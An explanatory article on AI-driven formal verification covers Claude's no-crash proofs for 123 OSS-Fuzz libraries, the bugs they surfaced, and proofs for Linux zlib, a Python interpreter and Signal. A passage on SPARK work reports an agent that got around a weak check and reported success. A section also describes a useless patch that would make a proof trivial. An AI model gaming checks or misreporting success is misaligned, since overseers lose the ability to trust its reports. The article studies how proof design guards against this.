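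There are published standards for what the Windows library does. Most libraries in OSS-Fuzz do things that are much less standardised, so proving their results correct would require many decisions like the one about repeated names in cJSON.

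## Which libraries were covered, and which needed patches first

Anthropic and Theorem took all 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz. Google accepts a project there only if many people use it or important systems depend on it, so these are established libraries that fuzzers have tested continuously, often for years, and most of the easy bugs are gone. A similar project on obscure libraries would probably have needed more patches.

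### What the selection favours

OSS-Fuzz tests more than 1,000 projects, so the 123 libraries are at most about an eighth of them. The rest include projects that nobody attempted and projects where Claude failed. Press accounts don't give either number, so it's impossible to calculate a success rate. Claude proved 239 entry points, which would be about 80% if it attempted 300 but only 24% if it attempted 1,000.

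The theorem's conditions exclude many projects. The machine model has only one thread, so programs that start several don't fit it. A library that loads plug-ins while it runs is hard to turn into a single static file. For a project written in Python, the proof would also have to cover the Python interpreter. The library must also compile for RISC-V with musl, and some libraries need patches first.

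The project also needs a suitable harness, one that reads a block of bytes and depends on little else. Code that decodes files and messages usually has one, but code that communicates with hardware or waits for replies from a server often doesn't. This bias toward decoders is reasonable for security, because they handle untrusted data and many serious memory errors have been in such code.

Compiling for RISC-V can also change which code the proof covers. Image and video libraries often contain handwritten x86 or ARM instructions for speed, with a slower version in C for other processors. If a RISC-V build uses the C version, the theorem doesn't cover the handwritten code that runs on most people's computers. Mistakes in calculating an address are at least as likely in that code as in the C version.

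The verified programs also tend to be small. OpenNET reports that a typical one has 18,000 instructions, which is at most 72 KB, since a RISC-V instruction normally takes two or four bytes. That includes the library, the harness, the parts of musl it uses and all the sanitizer checks. A large library can still be among the 123 if one of its harnesses needs only a small part of it.

### The libraries named so far

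Coverage of the project names five libraries, and libexpat appears as an example of where Claude found a bug:

| Library | What it does | Entry point | Among the 123? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cJSON | Reads and writes JSON | Parses a text, prints it and frees the memory | Yes |
| cpp-httplib | Web clients and servers | Not described in detail | Yes |
| libcups | Printing | Not described | Named in coverage |
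| freerdp | Remote desktop connections | Not described | Named in coverage |
| libzmq | Messages between programs | Not described | Named in coverage |
| libexpat | Reads XML | Not described | Not established |

The only code size reported for any of them is cJSON's 391 lines of C. The coverage also doesn't identify which of the first five needed patches.

Some of the libraries in the table are surprising for a project limited to one thread. Programs that use libzmq, for example, normally leave sending and receiving to background threads that the library starts. A single-threaded harness has to call a part of libzmq that works without those threads, such as its functions for converting binary data to text and back. A theorem about those functions would be useful to a program that decodes untrusted text, but it would not cover how libzmq handles a network connection.

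The problem is easier to see with freerdp, because many of its bugs are public. Anthropic's dashboard lists vulnerabilities that Claude models found in open-source software by any method. On 2 November 2026 it included 12 CVE records (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) for freerdp. Ten describe memory errors, which the no-crash property is meant to exclude. The other two describe logic bugs, and a program with either one could still satisfy a no-crash theorem. One lets an attacker bypass a check of the server's identity. The other lets a settings file add options to the command that starts the program, which can make the program run the attacker's commands.

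Even some of the ten memory errors could be outside such a theorem. One is in code that reads the Windows clipboard, which a Linux build wouldn't normally contain. Others are in code that handles sound, encryption and the user's clipboard, which a harness that only decodes pictures would not run. Someone deciding whether to rely on freerdp therefore needs to know the name of the harness, not just that freerdp is one of the 123 libraries.

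### How much is public

The 239 entry points average just under two per library. This average is a poor measure of how thoroughly a library was covered, because some OSS-Fuzz projects have one harness and others have dozens, and a library counts towards the 123 if Claude proved at least one entry point.

The first release of proofs covers 60 entry points in 25 libraries, a quarter of the entry points and a fifth of the libraries. Lim and colleagues counted 32 libraries with public proofs, so either Anthropic had added more by then or they counted differently.

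According to EconoTimes, the published material includes:

- proofs for targets that needed no code changes
- specifications for targets that Claude could not prove
- parts of the trusted base that had not been public before.

The specifications without proofs are useful because other people can try to prove or disprove the theorems. A theorem in this group may be true but too hard for Claude to prove, or false because of a bug nobody has found. An input that crashes the program in the model would show that the theorem is false, and Rocq's kernel can check any completed proof.

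Anthropic invited outsiders to verify the work. They can recheck the public proofs and read their statements, but they have to rely on Anthropic's account that Rocq accepted the withheld ones. Reading the published parts of the trusted base still helps with the withheld proofs, which use the same machine model.

EconoTimes doesn't explain why Anthropic held back the proofs that needed code changes. The likely reason is that publishing them would reveal the bugs. Each of these theorems contains the exact bytes of a patched program. An attacker could compile the library's current version the same way and compare the result with those bytes to find the code that Claude had to fix. Most users would still have the faulty version at that point.

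Anthropic's practice on its dashboard supports this explanation. Anthropic gives maintainers a disclosure window to prepare a fix, and it doesn't publish the project's name or the type of bug until that window closes. Before notifying the maintainers, it publishes only a date and a hash of the finding, a short code calculated from the full text. After sending the report, it adds the report's status, the severity assessments and the date of discovery. Nobody can work out the text from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that they haven't changed since the hash was published.

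The size of the release gives a rough idea of how often Claude had to change the code. If Anthropic published every proof that needed no code changes, the other 179 theorems, or 75%, are about modified programs. This is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because Anthropic may have held back some proofs for other reasons, and some changes may only have made a library compile for the model. But the number of bugs is consistent with a high share. Even 200 bugs, the fewest that "hundreds" could mean, would average 1.6 per library if they were all in the 123.

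### Proving, getting stuck and patching

Claude found many of these bugs because they prevented it from completing a proof. This example shows how that happens. A file consists of records, each with one byte that gives the record's length, followed by the data:

```c
while (pos != size) {
    uint8_t n = data[pos];
    memcpy(record, data + pos + 1, n);
    pos = pos + 1 + n;
}
```

The buffer `record` has room for 255 bytes, the largest value of *n*, so copying into it is safe. Reading from the file is safe only if the record ends before the file does:

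> *pos* + 1 + *n* ≤ *size*

At this point in the program, Claude could use only the facts that *pos* is less than *size* and *n* is at most 255, which weren't enough to continue the proof.

The next step is to look for numbers that satisfy the known facts but not the inequality. With *size* = 1, *pos* = 0 and *n* = 5, the left side is 6. These values describe a real file containing only the byte 5. The program tries to read five more bytes and goes past the end of the file's data. When the sanitized program runs on this file, AddressSanitizer stops it, which confirms the bug.

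A patch adds one line before the copy:

```c
if (n > size - pos - 1) break;
```

If the program gets past this line, then *n* ≤ *size* − *pos* − 1, which is the missing inequality in another form. Claude can then finish this part of the proof and go on to the next place it is stuck. It also has to recompile the library. A patch can change the addresses of functions it doesn't modify, so even a proof about unchanged C code may need repairs.

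A proof can also get stuck when there is no bug. Suppose Claude begins a proof about the patched loop without noting that *pos* never exceeds *size*. The proof must then cover the case where *pos* is 10 more than *size*. In that case, the subtraction in the new line would wrap around to a huge number, the check would allow any *n*, and the program would read the wrong memory. No file leads to this case, because *pos* starts at 0 and the patched loop never moves it past *size*. The proof needs the fact that *pos* never exceeds *size*, which Claude can establish by showing that it is true at the start and that every pass through the loop preserves it.

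Claude therefore has to decide each time whether to change the program or the proof. If it changes the program when it should have changed the proof, it adds a check that never does anything. The check is harmless apart from slowing the program somewhat, but maintainers may reject it.

A worse patch would be one that makes the theorem easy to prove by making the library useless:

```c
return 0;  /* first line of the parser */
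```

This version never crashes, and Rocq's kernel would accept a proof of that. One protection is to ask for a second theorem about what the patch changes, for which Claude earned extra credit. If *B* is the original program, *B′* the patched one and *A* the set of inputs that the patch affects, the theorem has this form:

> For every *x* that is not in *A*, *B* and *B′* give the same result on *x*.

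For the good patch, *A* contains only files whose last record is cut short, but for the useless patch it contains nearly every file, which a person reading the theorem would notice at once.

### Theorems about code that nobody has installed

For a library that needed a patch, up to three versions matter:

- The version people have installed, for which the no-crash theorem is false.
- Claude's patched copy, for which the theorem is proved.
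- The maintainers' next release, for which nobody has proved anything yet.

*Claude обнаружил сотни скрытых уязвимостей в ПО* describes the same process, in which Claude fixed the errors it found and wrote new proofs for the changed software. But users benefit only after the maintainers also fix the bug, and their fix may differ from Claude's. For example, they might reject a damaged file with an error message instead of quietly stopping in the middle. Their release will also usually contain months of other changes, so the theorem applies to it only if someone compiles that release and repeats the proof.

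The bug report is easier to pass on because a maintainer can check it by running the file that crashes the library. Even if Anthropic never published the proofs for the patched libraries, people who use those libraries would be safer once the fixes reached them.

### Bugs that fuzzing had missed

Claude found hundreds of bugs and, according to OpenNET, prepared fixes for them. The press coverage doesn't give the exact number of bugs or how many of them an attacker could use. In the total, a one-byte read past a buffer counts the same as an error that lets an attacker take over a server.

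One of the bugs makes a decompressor write outside its memory. *Claude обнаружил сотни скрытых уязвимостей в ПО* attributes it to a counter that underflows, which means that it drops below its smallest possible value. This code is a simple example of the same kind of mistake:

```c
uint32_t left = 10;
while (left > 0) {
    write_three_bytes(&out);
    left = left - 3;
}
```

The counter goes from 10 to 7, 4 and 1. The next subtraction should give −2, but the counter wraps around to 4,294,967,294. The loop continues and writes far past the end of the output.

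Nearly any test would find the mistake in this example, but the real one needs an unusual input of about 20 MB, many times larger than the files fuzzers normally try. Trying larger files wouldn't necessarily help, because a fuzzer progresses mostly by making small random changes, and it can try far fewer of them when each run has to process 20 MB. For a proof, Claude has to show that the counter is never smaller than the number subtracted from it, for files of every size up to the limit. The coverage doesn't name the decompressor, so it's unclear whether the 123 libraries include it.

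A bug in an image decoder needs even more, about 64 MB of data and over 2 GB of memory. libFuzzer, a fuzzer that OSS-Fuzz often uses, by default stops any run that takes more than 2,048 MB of memory, and OSS-Fuzz raises this limit only to 2,560 MB. A fuzzer that created the right file might therefore report that the program ran out of memory and never reach the bug. If this bug made a no-crash theorem false, the machine model's memory budget must be larger than 2 GB.

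Another program could read outside its memory depending on the order of its operations on file descriptors, the numbers that Linux gives to open files. Linux normally assigns the lowest free number. If a program closes number 0, the next file it opens gets that number, and code that uses 0 to mean "no file" will mistake that file for no file. Fuzzers usually start every run with the same files open, so they may never try the order that causes a problem. A proof has to cover every order that the program and the model allow.

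Claude also found a logic error that let users get around a limit on file uploads. A library can satisfy a no-crash theorem without enforcing such a limit, so Claude may have noticed the error while reading the code. But the error could have blocked a proof, for example one that used the limit to show that a buffer was large enough. The coverage doesn't identify the library, though cpp-httplib has a setting for the largest upload that a server accepts.

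### The bug in libexpat

The coverage identifies a public record for only one of these bugs, CVE-2026-56132 in libexpat, which many programs use to read XML. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-56132 (GCVE-0-2026-56132)* (2026), from Luxembourg's computer security response centre, describes it as a buffer overflow in versions before 2.8.2. It occurs because the library resizes an array incorrectly when several parsers share data.

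An XML file can begin with rules about which elements may appear and how they may be nested. Some of the rules can be in a separate file, and libexpat creates a second parser to read it. The two parsers share an array that keeps track of nested groups in the rules, but each has its own record of the array's size. In simplified form, the overflow can happen like this:

1. The first parser reads deeply nested rules and enlarges the array to 128 places.
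2. The second parser starts with a record of 32 places. When it needs more, it doubles that number and resizes the shared array to 64 places, which makes it smaller.
3. The first parser continues. Its own record still gives the size as 128, so it writes to place 100, outside the array.

Each parser's code looks reasonable on its own, and the fault appears only when both use the array in a particular order. Proving the write safe would require showing that the first parser's record always matches the array's real size, which would mean checking every piece of code that can change the array, including the second parser.

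CIRCL's record classifies the bug as "incorrect synchronization", a term that normally refers to threads. This bug can occur in a single thread, because the first parser waits while the second one runs. A single-threaded machine model can therefore include it.

Anthropic's dashboard rates the bug as medium severity. The CVE record includes a June 2026 assessment from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA knew of no attacks using the bug and considered it hard to exploit automatically, but judged that a successful attack could give total control of the affected software.

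OpenNET presents the bug as one Claude found while constructing proofs, but the dates leave some doubt. The CVE record appeared on 19 June 2026, four months before the announcement, and Anthropic described the proof work as taking a few weeks. Claude may have tried to prove something about libexpat early in the project, or it may have found the bug first in Anthropic's wider search for vulnerabilities. The dashboard entry doesn't record how Claude found the bug.

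It is also unclear whether libexpat is one of the 123 libraries. Claude found a bug in it but may not have completed a proof, and libexpat could be among the targets for which Anthropic published only a specification. If there is a proof, it may cover a release that already contained the maintainers' fix, in which case Claude would not have needed to patch this bug.

The fix for the libexpat bug did not reach everyone immediately. Debian's *CVE-2026-56132* tracks the fix in Debian, a widely used version of Linux. Debian 13 moved to libexpat 2.8.3, which includes the fix, while Debian 12 kept version 2.5.0 and added the fix to it. But the fixed Debian 12 package is in a separate archive of security updates, and the main archive still has a vulnerable one. A Debian 12 computer with libexpat 2.5.0 may therefore still lack the fix.

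### How many fixes maintainers have accepted

Press accounts don't report how many of Claude's patches from the proof project have been accepted by maintainers. The closest figures are on Anthropic's dashboard, which covers everything Claude models have found in open-source software, including bugs unrelated to the proofs:

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
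| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had responded to 71% of the reports and fixed 12% of the vulnerabilities. The 12% includes any fix they released, whether or not it used a patch from Claude. It will probably rise, because many of the reports are recent. Anthropic cautions that patches take a long time to create and may not be widely installed after release.

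The fix rate for the proof project could be higher or lower than the overall rate of 12%. A report that comes with a crashing input and a tested patch is easier to act on than a description of a possible problem, but a maintainer with a long list of reports might reasonably postpone a bug that takes a 64 MB image and 2 GB of memory to trigger. If the overall rate applied and Claude had found 300 bugs, maintainers would have fixed about 37 of them so far.

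## Stronger properties: matching a standard, a language or a protocol

This function checks a password, and a theorem that it never crashes would be true:

```c
int password_ok(const char *entered, const char *stored) {
    return strncmp(entered, stored, strlen(entered)) == 0;
}
```

`strncmp` compares two texts up to a given number of characters. The programmer gave it the length of the entered password, so someone who types only the first letter of the correct password gets in. Someone who types nothing also gets in, because comparing zero characters always gives a match. In 2017, security researchers found almost the same mistake in Intel's remote management system for business computers. An attacker could log in as administrator by sending an empty response.

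A parser can also return the wrong value without crashing. cJSON stores every number in a format with 53 bits of precision, so it reads 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992. A payment program that identified accounts by numbers this large could send money to the wrong account. This may not be a bug in cJSON, because the JSON standard lets parsers limit the precision of numbers.

### Why crash detectors miss logic bugs

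In software testing, an oracle is a rule for deciding whether a run went wrong. "The program crashed" is a general-purpose oracle because it works for both an image decoder and a web server. Logic bugs have no general-purpose oracle. Anthropic's December 2026 study defines them as behavior that conflicts with a program's implicit rules. It is obvious to a person that an empty password must not open an account, but the code above doesn't contain that rule, so a fuzzer can't check it.

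The researchers tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs without a general-purpose oracle, first on historical bugs and then in a search for unknown ones. The simplest methods worked best. A likely reason is that a model can often guess what a function should do from names, comments and surrounding code, and elaborate tools add little to that guess.

The two parts of the study complement each other. Because the historical bugs are already known, researchers can count how many each method misses, but a model may have read about those bugs in its training data. Unknown bugs avoid that problem, but nobody knows how many the model missed.

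Crashes are such a convenient oracle that they also influence which bugs people look for. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities with Claude by February 2026. They concentrated on memory corruption because crashes and AddressSanitizer make it easy to confirm. Their count is weak evidence of how many logic bugs the same projects contain.

One way to search for logic bugs is to guess the unwritten properties that code should have. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that infers such properties for a function and tests them on generated inputs. For example, a sorting function's output should contain the same items as its input. The agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, which are among the most popular Python packages. An inferred property can be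 wrong, so the researchers had to check the results extensively by hand.

Writing a formal description of a program also exposes logic bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude describe one of the company's toolkits in Lean, which led to 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus, who discuss this case, accept that the bugs were real but point out that finding them doesn't show whether the rest of the code is correct.

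### What functional correctness adds

To answer that question, someone has to write down what a correct result is. If *P*(*x*) is the program's output for the input *x*, and *S* is the set of acceptable pairs of inputs and outputs, functional correctness means:

> For every *x*, the pair (*x*, *P*(*x*)) is in *S*.

Under *S*, the password check could answer "yes" only if the two texts are equal. The function above violates *S* when someone enters an empty password, so nobody could prove it correct.

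OpenNET briefly describes two proofs of this kind from the October announcement. One is about the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format, and the other is about an interpreter for part of the Python language. Both are separate from the 123-library result, and neither specification comes from a fuzz harness.

### From RFC 1950 to a specification for zlib

The Linux kernel uses zlib, for example to compress files in the btrfs file system. Errors in kernel code are especially serious because it has access to the whole machine. Claude proved that the x86 version of the kernel's zlib code matches a formal version of RFC 1950, the public standard for the zlib format.

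RFC 1950 is written in English, so turning it into a specification means replacing sentences with formulas. A zlib stream normally consists of a two-byte header, the compressed data and a four-byte checksum. If *c* and *f* are the two header bytes, the standard's main rules about them are:

- The lower half of *c* must be 8, the number for the only compression method the standard defines.
- The upper half of *c*, which gives the size of the memory window, must be at most 7.
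- *c* × 256 + *f* must be a multiple of 31, which catches many damaged headers.

In Rocq, these rules could look like this (the name is invented):

```coq
Definition header_ok (c f : Z) : Prop :=
  c mod 16 = 8 /\ c / 16 <= 7 /\ (c * 256 + f) mod 31 = 0.
```

Many zlib streams start with the bytes 120 and 156. This header is valid because 120 divided by 16 is 7 with remainder 8, and 120 × 256 + 156 is 30,876, which is 31 × 996. A person can compare this definition with the standard line by line without reading the kernel's code.

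The checksum uses two running totals, *a* and *b*, which start at 1 and 0. For each byte of the original data, the program adds the byte to *a* and then adds *a* to *b*, keeping only the remainder of each total after division by 65,521. The text `ab` consists of the bytes 97 and 98, so *a* goes from 1 to 98 to 196, and *b* goes from 0 to 98 to 294. The stream ends with 294 and then 196, each stored as two bytes with the high byte first.

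RFC 1950 leaves the compressed data itself to another standard, RFC 1951. A specification that determines the decompressed result therefore has to include rules from both. One of the rules in RFC 1951 shows the difference between a safe program and a correct one. To save space, a stream can contain an instruction such as "go back 2 bytes and copy 5". If the output so far ends in `XY`, the copy has to reuse bytes that it has just written, and the result is `XYXYX`. A programmer might write:

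```c
memmove(out + pos, out + pos - 2, 5);
```

`memmove` copies the five bytes as they were before the copy began. The program therefore writes `XY` followed by three bytes that happened to be in the buffer already. If the buffer is large enough, every access is valid and the no-crash theorem remains true. But a theorem based on the standard would be false, because the standard requires

> *out*[*pos* + *i*] = *out*[*pos* + *i* − 2] for *i* = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, in that order

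and the third byte should be another `X`.

### Compression and decompression need different theorems

For a decompressor, the standard permits one result for each valid stream. Suppose *Z*(*s*, *x*) means that *s* is a valid zlib stream for the data *x*. A decompressor *D* is correct if:

> Whenever *Z*(*s*, *x*) holds, *D*(*s*) = *x*. If no such *x* exists, *D*(*s*) reports an error.

A compressor *C* has more freedom, because the same data has many valid streams. It can search hard for repetitions and produce a short stream, or search less and finish sooner. The standard requires only that *Z*(*C*(*x*), *x*) hold for every *x*. It is unclear from OpenNET's account whether Claude proved one of these statements or both.

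Both are stronger than the round-trip theorem about lean-zip, which shows only that decompression undoes compression. Suppose a compressor wrote the checksum with its least significant byte first, and its decompressor read it in the same order. The round trip would still work, but no other zlib program could read the files. A theorem that refers to the standard rules this out, because it compares each program with the format instead of with the other program.

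RFC 1950 doesn't define some of the kernel decompressor's behavior. The decompressor can receive a stream in several pieces and pause when its output buffer is full, but the standard describes only complete streams, so someone has to add rules for the pauses. The decompressor also has a mode that skips the header and checksum. Btrfs normally uses this mode because it has its own checksums. If the theorem covers only complete RFC 1950 streams, it doesn't directly apply to the way btrfs calls the code.

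A decompressor that follows the standard exactly can still produce enough output to cause problems. The format can shrink long runs of identical bytes by a factor of about 1,000, so a 10 MB stream may expand to roughly 10 GB. RFC 1950 allows this, and the calling program has to decide when to stop decompressing.

### Claude's model of x86

Theorem's model covers RISC-V, so the kernel proof needed another one for x86, which Claude wrote. Leip considers x86 notably harder to model than RISC-V. Its instructions have accumulated over more than 40 years, and many have exceptions. Here is one:

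```
mov eax, 5    ; write 5 to the lower 32 bits of a register
mov ax, 5     ; write 5 to the lower 16 bits of the same register
```

The first instruction also sets the register's upper 32 bits to zero, while the second leaves the other 48 bits unchanged, so a correct model must handle them differently.

Press accounts don't describe how Claude or the researchers tested the model. The usual method would be differential fuzzing against a real processor. Even widely used models can contain mistakes. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* reports a bug in the Sail model of RISC-V and 11 bugs in xv6, a small operating system, all found while AI agents were proving properties of xv6.

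The kernel's zlib code is easier to model than an ordinary x86 program. Linux developers compile most kernel code without vector instructions, so the model can probably leave out the AVX-512 instructions that complicated Zellic and V12's work. The code also runs inside the kernel and makes no system calls, so there is no need to model a Linux process.

A proof of functional correctness also tests the model in a way that a no-crash proof doesn't. If the model added two numbers incorrectly, a program might still exit normally in the model, and Claude could prove that it never crashes. But the checksum would be wrong, so the theorem about RFC 1950 would be false in the model. Claude would be unable to prove it for code that works on real computers, which would point to the mistake. This catches only errors in instructions that affect the result, and two errors could still cancel out.

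### An interpreter for part of Python

An interpreter reads a program and runs it. Python has no standard like RFC 1950 to compare an interpreter with, so in practice CPython's behavior serves as the standard. Andrews and Zhang explain that the reference manual covers normal use but little of what happens in odd cases, such as an object that changes a dictionary during a lookup of that object.

Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python in the programming language Rust and proved that it matches a formal description of that subset. It used Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs. In Verus, a programmer writes the specification next to the code. Division is a good example, because Python and Rust disagree about negative numbers. Python rounds −7 divided by 2 down to −4, while Rust drops the fraction and gives −3. A specification of Python's rule for positive divisors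 could look like this:

```rust
fn floor_div(a: i64, b: i64) -> (q: i64)
    requires b > 0
    ensures b * q <= a < b * q + b
```

The `requires` line limits the inputs, and the `ensures` line describes the result. For −7 and 2, −4 is right because −8 ≤ −7 < −6. Rust's answer, −3, fails because it would need −6 ≤ −7. If Claude had used Rust's division without correcting it, Verus would have rejected the proof.

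Verus translates such claims into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values that would make a claim false. If the solver proves that none exist, Verus accepts the claim. This saves a lot of work when it succeeds, but solvers can be unpredictable. Langley complains that in F*, another language that relies on a solver, it is easy to write something that keeps the solver running for hours.

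The trusted base also differs from that of the 123-library proofs. People have to trust Verus and its solver, which are much larger than Rocq's kernel. They also have to trust the Rust compiler, because the proof is about Rust source code.

### Comparing the interpreter with CPython

The proof shows that the interpreter follows the formal description of Python, but the description itself could be wrong. The researchers therefore ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both the new interpreter and CPython. According to OpenNET, the results agreed for 99.95% of them, and the rest were known edge cases.

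The proof and the test support each other. Let *I* be the interpreter, *S* the formal description and *C* CPython. For a program *p*, the two kinds of evidence are:

Claude proved that *I*(*p*) = *S*(*p*) for every program *p* in the subset. In tests, *I*(*p*) = *C*(*p*) for nearly all of 1.7 million programs *p*.

Together they show that *S* and *C* agree on nearly all the tested programs, even though *S* is harder to run than an interpreter. For other programs, the proof still guarantees that the interpreter follows *S*, but we can only estimate from the sample whether *S* matches CPython. Random programs also differ from the ones people write, so a feature that real programs use every day could be rare in the sample, or an edge case could be common.

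Anthropic also planted seven bugs to compare the two methods. Random testing missed five, and the proof missed none. A hypothetical example shows how a test can miss a bug. Suppose an interpreter stores whole numbers in 64 bits and changes to a larger format when a result doesn't fit. The smallest number that fits is −2⁶³, and dividing it by −1 gives 2⁶³, which is one more than the largest number that fits. If the programmer forgot this case, a test would reveal the bug only if it divided −2⁶³ by −1. To prove that division is correct, the solver has to cover all pairs of numbers, including that one.

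Random tests can also miss more common bugs. A bug that affects one random program in 10 million has only about a 16% chance of showing up in 1.7 million runs.

No correct proof is possible if a bug makes the interpreter break its specification, so the seven planted bugs tested only whether the specification was detailed enough to rule them out. It ruled out all seven, but that is a small sample. A specification that failed to rule out a third of all possible bugs of this sort would still rule out all seven about 6% of the time. The test also didn't cover mistakes in the specification itself, where Claude could have proved that the interpreter makes the same mistake.

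Andrews and Zhang instead copied CPython's own functions into Lean. By 9 November 2026, their agents had written 613,318 lines and covered 16% of CPython. The copies follow the original closely, so there is less doubt that they describe the real Python. But they also include the original's bugs, which Andrews and Zhang could identify only when they had an idea of how a function should behave. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash CPython or corrupt its memory.

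### Secrecy in Signal

Signal needs a different kind of specification from zlib because secrecy depends on what an attacker could work out. Looking at one encrypted message doesn't show whether a clever enough attacker could decrypt it, so a theorem has to cover every attacker of a certain kind.

Google DeepMind proved such theorems about libsignal, the library that does Signal's encryption, and published them in November 2026. Chaudhuri and colleagues cover two parts of Signal's protocol: PQXDH, a handshake in which two phones agree on a secret key, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys as the conversation continues.

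A simplified ratchet keeps a secret *k*ᵢ and uses it to calculate both the key for the current message and the next secret:

> message key: *m*ᵢ = *G*(*k*ᵢ)  next secret: *k*ᵢ₊₁ = *F*(*k*ᵢ)

*F* and *G* are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, so the ratchet provides forward secrecy. A thief who steals *k*₅ from a phone can calculate *m*₅, *k*₆, *m*₆ and so on, but can't work back to *k*₄ to read the fourth message.

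To protect later messages, the two phones also exchange new random material from time to time and mix a fresh shared secret into *k*. A thief who has only the old value can't calculate the new one. The proofs also cover this property, called post-compromise security, and authentication, which means that an attacker can't pass off a forged message as genuine.

A sound design doesn't help if the program implements a step incorrectly. If a programmer forgot to replace *k*ᵢ with *k*ᵢ₊₁, the phones would encrypt every message with the same key. The program wouldn't crash and both phones would display the right text, but a thief could read the whole conversation. The team therefore connected the protocol's security to the compiled code.

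Cryptographers have two main ways to define an attacker, and Google DeepMind used both. In a **symbolic** proof, encryption is a sealed box. The attacker can intercept, copy and replace messages, but can open a box only with the right key. In a **computational** proof, messages are strings of bits and the attacker is any program that runs in a reasonable time. The proof shows that breaking the protocol would require breaking one of its building blocks. In a simple case, the result has this form:

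> chance of breaking the protocol ≤ *n* × (chance of breaking the building block)

Here *n* might be the number of conversations the attacker can observe. The formula is useful only if the probability on the right-hand side is tiny. Nobody has proved this for the building blocks Signal uses, but cryptographers assume it because decades of attacks have failed.

According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers. A symbolic proof, which is the more idealised kind, covers the secrecy of the handshake against an attacker who records messages today and gets a quantum computer later.

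### Who wrote Signal's specifications

*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind statement that human experts reviewed every specification the AI agent wrote. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification, so the agents that wrote the proofs couldn't weaken the theorem. The project took four weeks.

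The agents also marked about 1% of the codebase for closer human review. If that means 1% of the Lean code, with its 6.5 million lines of proof, it would be some 65,000 lines, so the experts may have looked at more than the 26,000 trusted ones. (The summary of the company's announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, gives only "over three million" lines of proof.)

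*Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (Antipov, 2026) gives the size of the analysed code as 560 KB. An ARM instruction takes four bytes, so the code has at most about 140,000 instructions, with roughly 46 lines of proof for each. The no-crash proofs have about 33 lines per instruction. The comparison is loose because the projects used different proof assistants and processors, but it suggests that much of both proofs follows individual instructions. The stronger property mainly increases how much people have to specify and read.

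Specifications for cryptography are easy to get wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote security software in SPARK, a language designed for verification, and proved properties of that software. Some defects survived the proofs. One program passed every proof the tool required but derived its keys with two things in the wrong order. Another encoded data correctly for only one of the possible settings. An agent also got around a weak check and reported success.

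### Testing the Signal theorems on old bugs

The researchers found no new flaws in the parts of Signal they examined. That could mean the code is good or that the theorems are too weak to expose a flaw. To find out which, they put two historical bugs back into test versions of the program. EconoTimes reports that machine-checked proofs showed that each bug violated one of the symbolic security theorems.

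The agents proved that the theorem was false for the faulty program. This is better evidence than a failed attempt to prove the theorem, because agents can fail to prove a true theorem when the proof is too difficult. However, the test covered only two bugs, both already known. Both violated symbolic theorems, so the test provides less evidence about whether the computational theorems would expose a realistic mistake.

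Like the theorems about the 123 libraries, these are limited in what they cover. They concern a small command-line program that calls libsignal, and leave out whatever that program doesn't use. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, key generation and side channels among the exclusions. A side channel leaks information indirectly, for example when the time a phone takes to answer depends on its secret key. WhatsApp uses the same protocol, but the proofs don't cover its software.

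The protocol also depends on each person having the other's real identity key. Symbolic Software (2026) analysed Signal with its own tool, Verifpal, and considered an attacker who could replace both people's identity keys during the first exchange. All six security properties it checked failed, as expected, because each person had set up an encrypted conversation with the attacker. Signal lets users compare a "safety number" to detect this, but a proof about the code can't guarantee that they do.

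Researchers had verified protocol implementations at this level before. Nasrabadi (2025) presented CryptoBap, a framework for proving security properties of ARM and RISC-V machine code. Chaudhuri and colleagues say their work is new in connecting a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

### How the specifications compare

| Project | Source of the specification | What people must read | What the proof rules out | What remains possible |
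|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 libraries | Fuzz harnesses and one template | The template, the shared machine model and 239 harnesses | Crashes and detected memory errors in the calls the harnesses make | Wrong answers, and errors in other calls |
| Linux zlib | RFC 1950 | The formal version of the standard and the x86 model | Results that break the formal standard | Streams that expand enormously, and mistakes in code that calls zlib |
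| Python interpreter | The behavior of CPython | The formal description of the subset | Results that differ from that description | Differences between the description and CPython, and compiler errors |
| Signal | The protocol's security goals | About 26,000 lines | Attacks on one-to-one sessions that the attacker models include | Attacks on phones, key generation or group chats, and leaks through side channels |

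Press accounts don't give the lengths of the zlib and Python specifications. Both must get longer as they cover more behavior. Each feature added to the Python subset needs new rules, and people have to compare those rules with CPython.

The zlib project had the best source, because a public standard already described the right answer and many independent programs follow it. The JSON standard settles less, because it allows parsers to accept texts that aren't valid JSON. For example, cJSON reads `01` as 1, although JSON forbids the leading zero. A theorem based on the standard could require cJSON to read every valid text correctly, within stated limits on precision and nesting. For invalid texts, cJSON's developers would first have to decide what it should do.
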